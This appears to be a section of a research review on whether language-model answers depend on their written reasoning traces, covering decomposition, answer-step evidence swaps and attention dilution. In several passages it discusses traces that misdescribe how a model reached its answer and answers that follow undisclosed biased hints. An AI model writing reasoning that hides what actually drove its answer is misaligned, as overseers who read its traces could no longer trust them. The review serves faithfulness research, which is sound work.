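Creswell and Shanahan tested whether answers relied on the reasoning by giving science questions the context of a different question and giving ProofWriter puzzles the rules without the facts. They compared their system with two models, including the earlier EntailmentWriter, that can see the full input while writing a proof and then an answer.

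| System | Science: accuracy with wrong context | Science: gain with right context | Puzzles: accuracy with rules only | Puzzles: gain with full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference with Halter | 9.4% | 63.0 points | 29.5% | 48.8 points |
| Proof, then answer | 30.0% | 34.6 points | 61.2% | 4.3 points |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 23.0% | 27.0 points | 53.4% | 0.1 points |

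The two comparison models did almost as well on the puzzles without the facts, so their written proofs can't have mattered much. The science results are weaker evidence because guessing among four choices, as in the runway question, would score about 25%, close to what both comparison models got with the wrong context. Selection-Inference scored below that partly because it could return "Unknown".

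On the puzzles, with the facts missing, it correctly declined to answer 69.7% of the time, which means that nearly all the answers it did give were right. Some clue in the rules was apparently passing through the trace as well. The test also changes the context, not the trace, so it doesn't replace a deletion test. For the science questions, the design is a better reason to believe the answer depends on the trace, because the second stage of the Halter has little other information.

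Closing the route did not lower accuracy relative to these two models. On the science questions, Selection-Inference with the Halter scored 72.4%, compared with 64.6% for the model that wrote a proof and then an answer. With distractors added, the scores were 55.9% and 7.8%. The proof-writing model's drop is an extreme case of a real model failing to ignore text it doesn't need, although the distractors were present both when it wrote its proof and when it answered.

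In a third comparison, a model wrote the whole proof in one go and the Halter answered from it. Accuracy was 78.5% without distractors and 60.3% with them, a few points higher than with Selection-Inference, so much of the improvement came from the restricted answering component. However, the separate selection and inference steps reduced the share of problems with invented facts from 15% to 1% without distractors, and from 23% to 0% with them.

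Even with reference proofs, the Halter answered only 88.8% of the science questions correctly. Some of its errors may be due to its limited input, but Creswell and Shanahan did not measure its accuracy with the passages included.

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) later made a comparison of that kind in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, with questions in place of passages. They trained one version of a model to answer from its trace alone and a matched version that could also see the question. Across five datasets, mean accuracy was 66.6% for the trace-only version and 70.2% for the version that also saw the question. The gap was widest on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, at 55.5% against 68.7%. On the ARC science questions, the trace-only version did slightly better, at 79.9% against 78.6%.

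As expected, damaging the trace generally hurt the version without the question more. But this extra dependence on the trace did not match the accuracy lost by removing the question. On ARC, removing the question did not lower accuracy, yet the version without it lost 25.0 points more than the other when its trace was damaged. On MMLU, removing the question lowered accuracy by 13.2 points, but damaging the trace hurt that version by only 4.4 points more. So making an answer depend on its trace does not seem to lower accuracy by a fixed amount.

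Viteri and colleagues don't claim that their traces are fully faithful. A model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a trace that leads to it. The answer would depend on the trace, and the trace would be sufficient for the answer step, but it would still misdescribe how the model got there. Other researchers have since masked the direct route from the question to the answer during training instead of removing the question.

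### Splitting the question into separate contexts

A less drastic approach restricts what the model sees while it reasons. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting a chat model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. In the third, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context.

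For the question "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", the subquestions ask when each band formed. In factored decomposition, the model answers "1996" and "2004" without seeing the original question, so a user's hint in that question can't affect either date unless the subquestion repeats it. A final prompt then gives the model all the subquestions and their answers, along with the original question and the choices, so the model can still answer directly from the original question without using the subanswers.

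The study used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets and supplied no passages, so it tests the influence of the question rather than that of retrieved evidence.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncating the reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
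| Accuracy change with a biased prompt | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The last row averages two kinds of bias: a wrong answer suggested by the user, and worked examples whose correct choice is always A. Nearly all the difference between the methods comes from the suggested answer, which lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with a chain of thought and 9.2 points with factored decomposition.

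Factored decomposition did best on all three faithfulness measures, but it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the gain from reasoning. One reason is that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. Like the lossy summary, these subquestions left out information needed to answer them.

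Chain-of-thought decomposition (the middle column) leaves the direct route as open as an ordinary chain of thought does. Accuracy hardly changed, but an added mistake altered the answer three times as often. Sensitivity to truncation barely changed, and the effect of bias got worse. The mistake score must therefore partly reflect the format of the reasoning. Perhaps a short subanswer gives the model fewer chances to notice an error and correct it.

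The method's benefit is less clear for newer models. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) reimplemented factored decomposition for three of them in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* and tested it on questions that invite social stereotypes. Their main score is the correlation between how much each piece of information affects the answer and how often the explanation credits it. This is closer to a measure of disclosure than of trace dependence. The score rose from 0.780 to 0.825 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.733 to 0.781 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.622 to 0.717 for Gemma-4-12B, but the intervals overlap for all three models.

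Luo and colleagues also point out that, even with separate contexts, the model has the full input when it chooses its subquestions, so a hidden influence can steer the choice. The selection step in Selection-Inference has the same weakness, since it receives the question and all the facts. A model biased towards Pearl Jam can pick facts about Pearl Jam, and every later step will follow logically from them.

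Their remedy closes the direct route selectively by having a second model list the pieces of information in the input and delete those the explanation doesn't credit. The first model then answers the reduced question from scratch. On the stereotype questions, this raised Gemma-4-12B's score from 0.622 to 0.819 but left Qwen3.5-9B's almost unchanged at 0.786. The smaller Qwen model credited different information each time it was asked, so the deletions varied from run to run and introduced new hidden influences.

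In the Malfunkshun example, this method would delete a friend's suggestion that doesn't appear in the trace, which is what most users would want. But if the trace contained the false claim that Wood had sung with Pearl Jam and no mention of Malfunkshun, the method might also delete the sentence that could have corrected the error.

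## Experiments that change the evidence available at the answer step

Selection-Inference and the trace-only models were designed to withhold the context from the answer step. Li and colleagues instead kept each stored trace fixed and changed the passages given to the answer step.

The models answered in two ways. The first, continuation, is close to how a reasoning model normally answers. The system rebuilds the original prompt with the chosen passages, puts the stored trace back into the model's thinking section, and closes that section so that the model goes straight to a short answer. The second, a separate answer call, resembles a system that passes notes from one stage to the next. It is a new request with thinking turned off, containing the question, the trace as ordinary user text, and then the passages.

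### Accuracy and the value of the trace together

Four of the conditions Li and colleagues ran are enough to measure both sides of the trade-off, although they don't make this comparison. The benefit of the trace is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it, calculated once without passages at the answer step and once with them. Each cell in the table gives the figure without passages first, then the figure with them. Accuracy is the percentage of exactly right answers, and the benefit is in percentage points, calculated from rounded figures.

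| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy with trace | HotpotQA: benefit of trace | MuSiQue: accuracy with trace | MuSiQue: benefit of trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7 → 48.0 | 37.4 → 6.5 | 30.3 → 29.6 | 28.5 → 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 → 50.9 | 22.8 → 4.3 | 29.3 → 35.0 | 26.7 → 12.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.6 → 53.2 | 34.5 → 9.6 | 33.5 → 35.9 | 30.0 → 10.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8 → 53.2 | 32.1 → 5.8 | 29.5 → 38.6 | 25.5 → 9.7 |
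| Qwen3.5-4B | 56.2 → 61.8 | 38.3 → 7.5 | 25.4 → 38.5 | 21.8 → 11.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 57.0 → 58.6 | 40.9 → 9.1 | 31.7 → 37.2 | 29.1 → 15.4 |

The benefit of the trace fell in all 12 cases. Accuracy rose in 10 of them and fell in the other two, which were Qwen3-4B on each dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model outside these 12 cases, answered 1,205 of the HotpotQA questions. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 63.7% to 62.5%, while the benefit of its trace fell from 32.7 points to 5.1.

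The largest gains came where the traces were incomplete. Only 49.2% of Qwen3-8B's HotpotQA traces contained the correct answer, compared with at least 75% for the other models in the table. On MuSiQue, 61.2% of Qwen3.5-4B's traces and 38.9% of Qwen3-32B's were empty, so the "trace alone" condition often provided no reasoning. Without these three cases and Qwen3-4B, the gains range from 1.6 to 5.7 points. The 100-question example would suggest larger gains with incomplete traces, since passages can correct an answer only if the trace alone would have led to a wrong one.

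The models still used their traces when all the passages were present. Deleting the trace changed 44.8% of Qwen3-4B's answers on HotpotQA, although it lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points. Deleting all the passages and keeping the trace changed 24.0%. In 8 of the 12 cases, deleting the trace changed more answers than deleting the passages did. Li and colleagues don't report how many answers change when the trace is deleted and there are no passages, so the only evidence that dependence falls comes from accuracy, which the trace has less room to improve when the passages are present.

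Li and colleagues also ran a version for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B in which they blocked the answer step's access to the passages instead of deleting them. The answer step could still use the vectors the model had computed for its trace with the passages in context. For Qwen3-14B, the gain from having the passages at the answer step shrank from 2.6 points to 1.3 on HotpotQA, and from 2.4 to 0.4 on MuSiQue. Those vectors may already have held some of what the passages would have added. But Qwen3-4B did slightly worse with the trace alone in this version than in the main one, so the evidence for this is weak.

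No other study appears to have added passages only at the answer step and reported both accuracy and trace dependence. These conditions from Li and colleagues are therefore the closest thing to a direct test, and the joint effect has to be inferred from separate results. Most related work changes either the passages or the reasoning, but not both. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed, replaced and duplicated single passages for Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2. Removing or replacing a supporting passage made answers much less accurate, and removing both supporting passages lowered accuracy far more than removing either one. But they use "trace" to mean a log of the passages the model reports using, its answer, its confidence and a brief rationale. They didn't alter any reasoning to see whether the answer would change.

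*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on 6,828 school science questions with thinking on and off, adding short snippets of helpful, irrelevant or misleading information. One set of helpful snippets raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking on from 96.2% to 97.1%, but reduced the accuracy gained by turning thinking on from 9.9 percentage points to 6.8. For Hunyuan-7B, accuracy with thinking on rose from 83.1% to 89.3% and the gain fell from 13.0 points to 7.7.

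A second set of helpful snippets didn't reproduce this apparent trade-off. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 94.3% and left Hunyuan-7B's gain from thinking at 13.2 points. The models could also see the snippets while they reasoned, so the snippets could have improved the trace as well as helped the models answer without relying on it. Misleading snippets reduced Qwen3-8B's gain from thinking even more, to between 3 and 4 points, and cut its accuracy with thinking by 16 to 19 points. Added text can therefore make written reasoning less valuable by corrupting it rather than by making it redundant.

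### Which source wins a conflict

The conflict test from Li and colleagues shows more directly whether the answer step follows the trace or the passage. In one case, they changed the comedian Jimmy Fallon's birthplace in a passage, had Gemma4-E4B write a trace from the edited passage, and then restored the original. The model repeated the false birthplace when it continued from its trace, but gave the correct one in a separate call with the same trace and restored passage.

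They ran this test on three models in both set-ups. On the same pairs of passages, they also measured the benefit of the trace when trace and evidence agreed. These results are with gold evidence only:

| Dataset and model | Benefit of trace, continuation | Benefit of trace, separate call | Follows evidence, continuation | Follows evidence, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
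| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 points | 8.3 points | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 6.6 points | 3.7 points | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 13.7 points | 11.1 points | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 14.4 points | 19.0 points | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 14.1 points | 9.6 points | 10.7% | 40.7% |

Using a separate call raised the share of answers that followed the evidence by 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points. The benefit of the trace differed between the two set-ups by at most 4.7 points, and neither consistently benefited more, so a deletion test alone would not have revealed the difference in how often answers followed the evidence.

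When the trace and evidence agreed, the separate call was at most 1.9 points less accurate than continuation for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B, and more accurate for Qwen3-14B. Model size made less difference than the set-up. When four sizes of Qwen3 answered the same conflict cases by continuation, the largest gave the answer supported by the evidence in 21.4% of HotpotQA cases and the smallest in 8.7%.

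This is the clearest example of the trade-off in these experiments. After the evidence changes, continuation usually gives an answer that matches the stated reasoning but contradicts the current passages. A separate call is correct more often, but its correct answers differ from the one the recorded trace supports. The conflicts are artificial, though, and each trace states its conclusion plainly. A vaguer trace might influence the answer less.

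DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the strongest tendency to follow a trace more often when the trace stated the original answer. When the model answered in a separate call, it followed the evidence in 77.9% of conflicts where the trace stated the made-up answer, but in only 38.9% where the trace stated the original answer.

### The order of trace and passages

Continuation and the separate call differ in where the trace sits, which text comes last and what instruction the model gets. To find out which difference matters, Li and colleagues changed only the order within the separate call, putting the passages before the trace. On HotpotQA, this reduced the share of conflicts in which Gemma4-E4B followed the evidence from 74.2% to 37.8%, and the share for Qwen3-14B from 60.1% to 28.8%. Across both datasets, this change accounts for 60% to 91% of the gap between the two set-ups for these models.

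Order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b. Its rate fell from 78.0% to 70.8% on HotpotQA, so most of its gap must come from the trace's position in the thinking block, the instruction, or both. When the trace was labelled as the model's own earlier reasoning, the models followed the evidence 3.2 to 7.7 points more often and did not defer more to the trace.

Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, also found that putting the trace first helps, though they did so for a different purpose. They had three large models work through each very long input five times, then gave each model the same input with its own five traces and let it reason again. Traces placed before the input beat the same traces placed after it in 26 of 27 comparisons. The largest difference was on a task that involved finding a node's predecessors in a long list of links. On that task, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got 29.2% exactly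 right on its first pass, 43.0% with the traces after the list and 81.8% with the traces before it.

Zou and Tang explain that a transformer computes each token's vector without using later tokens. A trace can therefore affect how the model represents the passages only if it comes before them, where the model can use it to decide what to look for. To show how much the order could matter, they consider an idealized reader that goes through a text once, updating a state as it goes. Suppose there are 8 possible states. If the reader knows the starting state in advance, it needs to remember only the current one, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it learns the starting state only at the end, it may have to remember where each of the 8 would have led, which takes 8 × 3 = 24 bits. In general, for *S* states, the requirement grows from log₂ *S* bits to *S* log₂ *S*. This is a worst case, and a real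 transformer can look back at the whole text.

Putting the passages last made models less likely to follow a wrong trace in one study and better able to use a helpful one in the other. These results are compatible because a trace can help the model find the relevant passages without its conclusion determining the answer. But Zou and Tang didn't test conflicting traces. Their models also wrote new reasoning before answering, so their result doesn't isolate the effect on the answer step.

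### What the answer step takes from the trace

The answer step seems to use mostly the conclusion of the reasoning trace. Li and colleagues split traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B into the final line and everything before it, then supplied each part separately, along with all the passages.

| Text in place of the trace | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
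| Whole trace | 48.0% | 53.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Final line only | 46.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| All but the final line | 42.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| Gold sentences, same length as the trace | 47.5% | 51.6% | 32.6% | 38.1% |
| Trace from another question | 7.2% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Placeholder (no trace) | 41.8% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 25.6% |

The final line alone came within 2.0 points of the whole trace in every case. On HotpotQA, the earlier lines alone barely helped Qwen3-4B, which scored 42.1% with them and 41.8% with no trace. For Qwen3-14B on the same dataset, the earlier lines alone added 6.5 points and the final line alone added 8.5. The two gains overlap because a larger model can often work out the conclusion from the earlier steps, or because those steps already name the answer.

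Gold sentences did about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and better on MuSiQue. For these questions, then, much of the trace's value lies in gathering the right facts in one place, and the answer step doesn't need the reasoning that connects them. However, the experimenters used human annotations to choose the sentences, so a real system could not easily make the same substitution.

Traces strongly influence answers even when the passages are present. Given a trace from another question, the models scored less than 9% on HotpotQA, although the passages contained all the information they needed and they would have scored at least 41% by ignoring the trace. A smaller edit had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of a distractor passage, 39.9% to 63.6% of previously right answers became wrong across four sizes of Qwen3. Deleting the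 step closest to a gold sentence made only 5.4% to 16.3% wrong. All of these results come from continuation, the set-up in which traces influence answers most.

This is a problem for anyone who reads a trace as an explanation, because the answer may depend heavily on the trace as a whole but very little on the steps meant to justify the conclusion.

### Distractors make the trace more valuable

Added text does not always weaken the tie between answer and trace. When Li and colleagues added distractors to the conflict-test pairs, with trace and evidence in agreement, accuracy depended more on the trace. With gold evidence only, the trace added 3.7 to 8.3 points of accuracy on HotpotQA and 9.6 to 19.0 on MuSiQue. With distractors included, the gain from the trace was between 11.1 and 22.5 points on HotpotQA, and on MuSiQue it was between 34.5 and 45.5.

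This happens because the distractors mainly hurt answers given without a trace. When gpt-oss-20b answered HotpotQA questions by continuation, they lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 81.8% when it had no trace, but only from 96.7% to 96.5% when it had one. In the Malfunkshun example, if the trace already names Wood's earlier band, the model doesn't have to find two useful passages among ten at the answer step.

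The conflict results show the same pattern when the answer comes from a separate call. Distractors lowered the rate at which answers followed the evidence for all three models on both datasets. On MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b's rate fell from 62.1% to 41.3%, and the model went from mostly following the evidence to mostly following the outdated trace. Gemma4-E4B's rate barely changed on HotpotQA, from 74.2% to 73.9%. Under continuation, few answers followed the evidence even without distractors, and adding them produced small increases in some cases and small decreases in others.

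These traces were unusually good because the models wrote them from gold evidence alone, and Li and colleagues kept only those that stated the intended answer. In ordinary use, the distractors are present while the model reasons and make some traces worse, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

Even so, the content of the added text matters as well as its length. The ten passages in the first comparison made the trace less valuable because some of them could replace it, whereas the eight distractors only make the answer harder to find outside the trace. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest attention explanation, in which a longer input draws attention away from the trace whatever the extra text contains.

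### Correcting a trace that turns out to be wrong

Good evidence helps most if the model has it before writing the trace. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% with all the passages present at both steps. Removing the distractors only at the answer step raised this to 39.5%, while removing them before the model reasoned raised it to 47.0%.

A trace written from poor evidence can be worse than no trace. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write traces from distractors alone and then gave the answer step the gold evidence. The model got 12.7% of HotpotQA questions right, compared with 43.6% when it had no trace and all ten passages. With traces written from gold evidence, it scored 56.0% when the answer step also had gold evidence and still scored 52.5% when that step had only distractors.

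When the reasoning trace is bad, supplying gold evidence at the answer step corrects more answers in a separate call than under continuation. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,578 HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b had answered wrongly in both set-ups when given only distractors at both steps. Adding gold evidence at the answer step corrected 4.1% of them under continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. Replacing the trace with a new one written from gold evidence corrected 49.8% and 49.7%, so the choice of set-up mattered only when the bad trace remained.

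A system that receives new evidence has no advance indication of whether the old trace is wrong, so Li and colleagues also tried two general remedies on Qwen3-14B's conflicts. Verify kept the trace in the thinking block and added an instruction to check each step against the evidence and follow the evidence if the two disagreed. Re-reason started a new round of reasoning and presented the old trace as earlier notes that might be outdated or wrong.

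| Method on HotpotQA | Follows the old trace | Follows the evidence | Neither or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Verify | 73.6% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Re-reason | 4.4% | 86.6% | 9.0% |

Re-reasoning came close to the 90.2% that the model scored when it first reasoned from the same evidence, but it used about twice as much text, 145 tokens per answer instead of 77. On MuSiQue, Re-reasoning followed the evidence in 80.8% of conflicts, while Verify did so in 9.8%.

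The old trace took up about 68 of Verify's 77 tokens, which left around 9 for the answer and no space to write out a check. Verify's failure therefore doesn't show that the model can't check its reasoning. Re-reason gave the model space for a check but also warned it more directly that the notes could be wrong, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the space from the effect of the warning. It does show that an instruction to verify doesn't protect against errors in the notes if the model has to answer at once.

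Re-reasoning is also the more promising remedy for someone who wants to read the explanation. The separate call corrects an answer but leaves the mistaken trace in place, while re-reasoning uses the current evidence to produce a new trace, which can at least support the new answer. Li and colleagues didn't delete these new traces, so we don't know how much the answers depended on them.

### Accuracy gains with little sign of trace dependence

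In the Li experiments, new evidence improved answers through a route around an old trace. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, changed the reasoning instead, to help models cope with false passages. Their prompt takes the model through five steps:

1. State the answer that the passage implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
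4. If they conflict, pick out the claim that causes the conflict and judge whether it contradicts established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

The test of the five-step prompt used 2,250 questions whose passages had been altered with a swapped name, a changed date, a contradiction or distracting material. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 63.0% with an ordinary prompt to 78.1% with the five-step prompt. A simpler instruction to override the passage when it conflicts with established facts reached 73.5%, so it accounts for much of the gain. The five-step prompt also improved all three Claude models: Haiku 4.5 from 79.0% to 81.2%, Sonnet 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.6% and Opus 4.6 from 79.4% to 82.0%.

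To test whether the answers depended on the written steps, Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" and had the models answer. They measured sensitivity as the share of the original accuracy lost. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, a sensitivity of 64.1%. The Claude models' sensitivity was between −3% and +7%, and Sonnet and Opus were slightly more accurate with the inserted sentence.

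The near-zero scores don't establish that the Claude models improved without using their written reasoning. The inserted sentence is partly an instruction, and Gemini may simply have followed it. A Claude model that used its trace to identify the sentence as false and then disregarded it would also score near zero, like the arithmetic model that openly corrected inserted errors. The score is also a net change in accuracy, which can hide changed answers. Chen and colleagues ran each condition once and didn't do paired significance tests on the small Claude differences.

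The experiment shows that a gain in accuracy can carry over from one model to another even when a large score on a dependence test does not. Because it kept the passages in view throughout and didn't vary them at the answer step, it doesn't show that a direct route from the passages to the answer caused this difference.

With unaltered passages, the prompt also lowered Gemini's accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. Over altered and unaltered passages together, the two prompts tied. Asking a model to doubt its evidence helps when the evidence is false, but most retrieved passages are not deliberately altered.

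### When extra passages lower accuracy

Extra context can also fail to improve accuracy. Restoring the passages made Qwen3-4B less accurate, apparently mainly because of the distractors. On HotpotQA, it scored 50.7% with its trace alone, 50.2% with gold evidence added and 48.0% with distractors added as well. On MuSiQue, gold evidence raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.2%, but adding the distractors lowered it to 29.6%. When Li and colleagues added only distractors to the trace, accuracy fell in 9 of 12 cases, by up to 6.0 points.

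Larger models have the same problem when the passages are present from the start. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, tested 14 models on difficult questions drawn from recent theoretical papers. Average accuracy was 55.9% with no documents, 62.9% with only the relevant documents, and 51.2% with the relevant documents plus distractors on the same topics. Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set than with no documents, including Gemini 3 Pro, which dropped from 64.2% to 53.7%.

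The other two models improved with the full set. GPT-5.2 went from 65.8% to 71.1%, almost the same as the 71.4% it scored with only the relevant documents, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 60.5% to 66.0%. So the harm isn't inevitable, and some of it may come from the test, because Ying and colleagues removed the middle of texts longer than 30,000 characters, which could have taken out evidence a model needed.

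Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added misleading or unrelated text to 11 tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. All seven reasoning models they tested got worse on average. Random documents lowered the combined score by 7.6% to 64.2%, and distractors written to resemble the question lowered it by 30.3% to 80.6%. The largest drops are partly due to combining the tests with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. For the model with the 80.6% drop, an ordinary average of the same scores would have fallen by about 45%.

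False passages can lower accuracy more than irrelevant ones. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a common misconception as its only passage, the model answered 15.0% of 500 questions correctly with an ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the five-step prompt. They didn't test these questions without a passage, so the size of the drop is unknown. They chose the misconceptions to be as misleading as possible, and a real search would return such passages less often.

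Adding irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can still retrieve the relevant facts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant essays between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when blank spaces replaced the essays, and even when the model could attend only to the relevant text. The effect of blank padding varied a lot between models and tasks. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, while a Gemini model improved on school maths. Newer models may cope better with long inputs.

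Du and colleagues improved accuracy by having the model recite the relevant evidence and then answer from a new, shorter prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on a long-context test rose by up to 4%. The recited evidence serves the same purpose as the gold sentences that could replace a trace, but the model selects it without human annotations.

*Thinking as Compression* (2026) takes this further by training a model to write traces that replace the passages. A second model answers from the question and the trace, which is limited to a quarter of the passages' length. Across four question-answering datasets, Qwen3-8B's answers were exactly right 51.2% of the time on average with the traces, compared with 40.5% with the full passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it scored lower with the traces (36.5%) than with the passages (46.4%). The model that wrote the traces had trained on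 questions from the same four datasets, while the full-passage model had not, so the comparison favours the traces. The study never gave the answering model both the trace and the passages, so it is unclear whether the passages would still help when a model has been trained to write traces that replace them.

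## Dispersed attention as an explanation

Attention weights always sum to 1, so when passages are added to the context, they and the reasoning trace share a fixed total at the answer step. According to the dispersed-attention hypothesis, much of the weight on the passages would otherwise go to the trace, so the trace influences the answer less. This could explain the weaker dependence on the trace but not the higher accuracy. Spreading attention more thinly gives the model no new information, so any gain in accuracy has to come from what the passages contain.

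To set the weights, the model gives each earlier token *j* a score s_j, which measures how well that token's vector matches the vector at the current position. The softmax then turns scores into weights:

α_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

Take one token with score s*, such as "Malfunkshun" in the last line of the trace, and suppose that *m* other tokens score no more than *d* below it. Each of these rivals adds at least e^(s* − d) to the sum, so

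α* ≤ e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + m · e^(s* − d)) = 1 / (1 + m · e^(−d))

The token gets at most 10% of the attention weight if nine other tokens have the same score, and at most 7% if 100 other tokens score 2 points lower.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution. If the number of close rivals grows in proportion to the length of the input, the token's weight shrinks towards zero. They also work out how far ahead a token must be to avoid this. If each of the other T − 1 tokens scores at least *d* lower, the token's weight is at least 1 / (1 + (T − 1) · e^(−d)). To guarantee it a share of 1 − ε, the margin has to satisfy

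d ≥ ln[(T − 1)(1 − ε) / ε]

To guarantee itself half the attention weight, a token must outscore every other token by ln(T − 1), where T is the number of tokens. That margin is 6.9 points among 1,000 tokens and 11.5 among 100,000, and every tenfold increase in length adds 2.3. This is the worst case, in which all the other tokens score as high as the margin allows. Most text in a real input scores much lower.

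The same formula gives the share of a whole trace. Suppose that a trace has 200 tokens, each with a score of 2, and that neutral tokens score 0 and strong rivals 5. These figures are invented:

| Text beside the trace | Trace's part of the sum | Other text's part | Trace's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 neutral tokens | 1,478 | 500 | 75% |
| 5,000 neutral tokens | 1,478 | 5,000 | 23% |
| 500 neutral tokens and 50 strong rivals | 1,478 | 7,921 | 16% |

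Fifty high-scoring competing tokens reduce the trace's share of attention more than 4,500 extra neutral tokens do. But attention scores aren't fixed, and a model could compensate for longer input by scoring the trace higher. With 5,000 neutral tokens, raising the trace's score by 2.3 points would bring its share back to 75%.

The formula also limits what dispersal can explain. The ratio between two tokens' weights is e^(s_i − s_j), whatever else is in the input. If distractors leave the other scores alone, they shrink the attention shares of the trace and the gold evidence by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. In the conflict test by Li and colleagues, however, distractors usually shifted answers towards the trace when the model answered in a separate call. Changing the order of the trace and passages also changed which one the answers followed, even though the amount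 of text stayed the same. Either the scores or the way the model used what it attended to must have changed.

Much of the weight may go to the first few tokens of the input instead of the trace or the passages. Transformers tend to put a lot of attention on these tokens, called attention sinks, which absorb weight when nothing else is a strong match. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSFT*, measured attention in a 7-billion-parameter model on one 4,096-token transcript of an AI agent's work. Five sink tokens received 30.1% of the response's attention, while all the prompts and tool results together received 13.5%. A sink reduces the trace's share, but it also makes that share fall proportionally less as context is added. If the invented example had one sink token with a score of 8.5, going from 500 to 5,000 neutral tokens would reduce the trace's share from 21% to 13%, compared with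 75% to 23% without the sink.

### Competing text and neutral text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether competing statements do more harm than length in practice. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the length and the statement's position fixed and filled the rest with either neutral text or similar statements about nouns drawn at random from a list of 51, so some of those statements gave the river a different code.

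Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral text. With similar statements in the same places, it was right 11% to 21% of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from rival codes for the same noun. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models were right 97% to 100% of the time with no rival code and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one.

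Liu also recorded the final token's attention to the correct statement, using the eight attention heads that attended to it most in a short input. Attention heads are parallel units in each layer that each compute their own set of weights. Over 126,473 trials, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the right code's probability fell, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely changed until the weight on the statement dropped to about 0.35, then worsened quickly. If attention to a trace works the same way, passages could draw much of the weight away from it before the answer changes.

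These results fit the softmax formula well, but they don't show that thin attention caused the errors. Liu did not intervene on attention, and rival codes create a problem that more attention wouldn't solve, because nothing in the input marks one code as the right one. At 32,000 tokens, inputs had about 50 rivals on average. Guessing evenly among 51 codes would lower the log-probability of the right one by about 3.9, and the median drop was 4.8. The model was not only guessing, though, because its accuracy was well above the 2% that guessing would give. In inputs without a rival code, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

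Passages and traces usually agree, so the inputs without rival codes better represent ordinary use. On those inputs, deleting the trace may change fewer answers because the passages draw attention away from it, or because they make it redundant. A deletion test can't distinguish these explanations.

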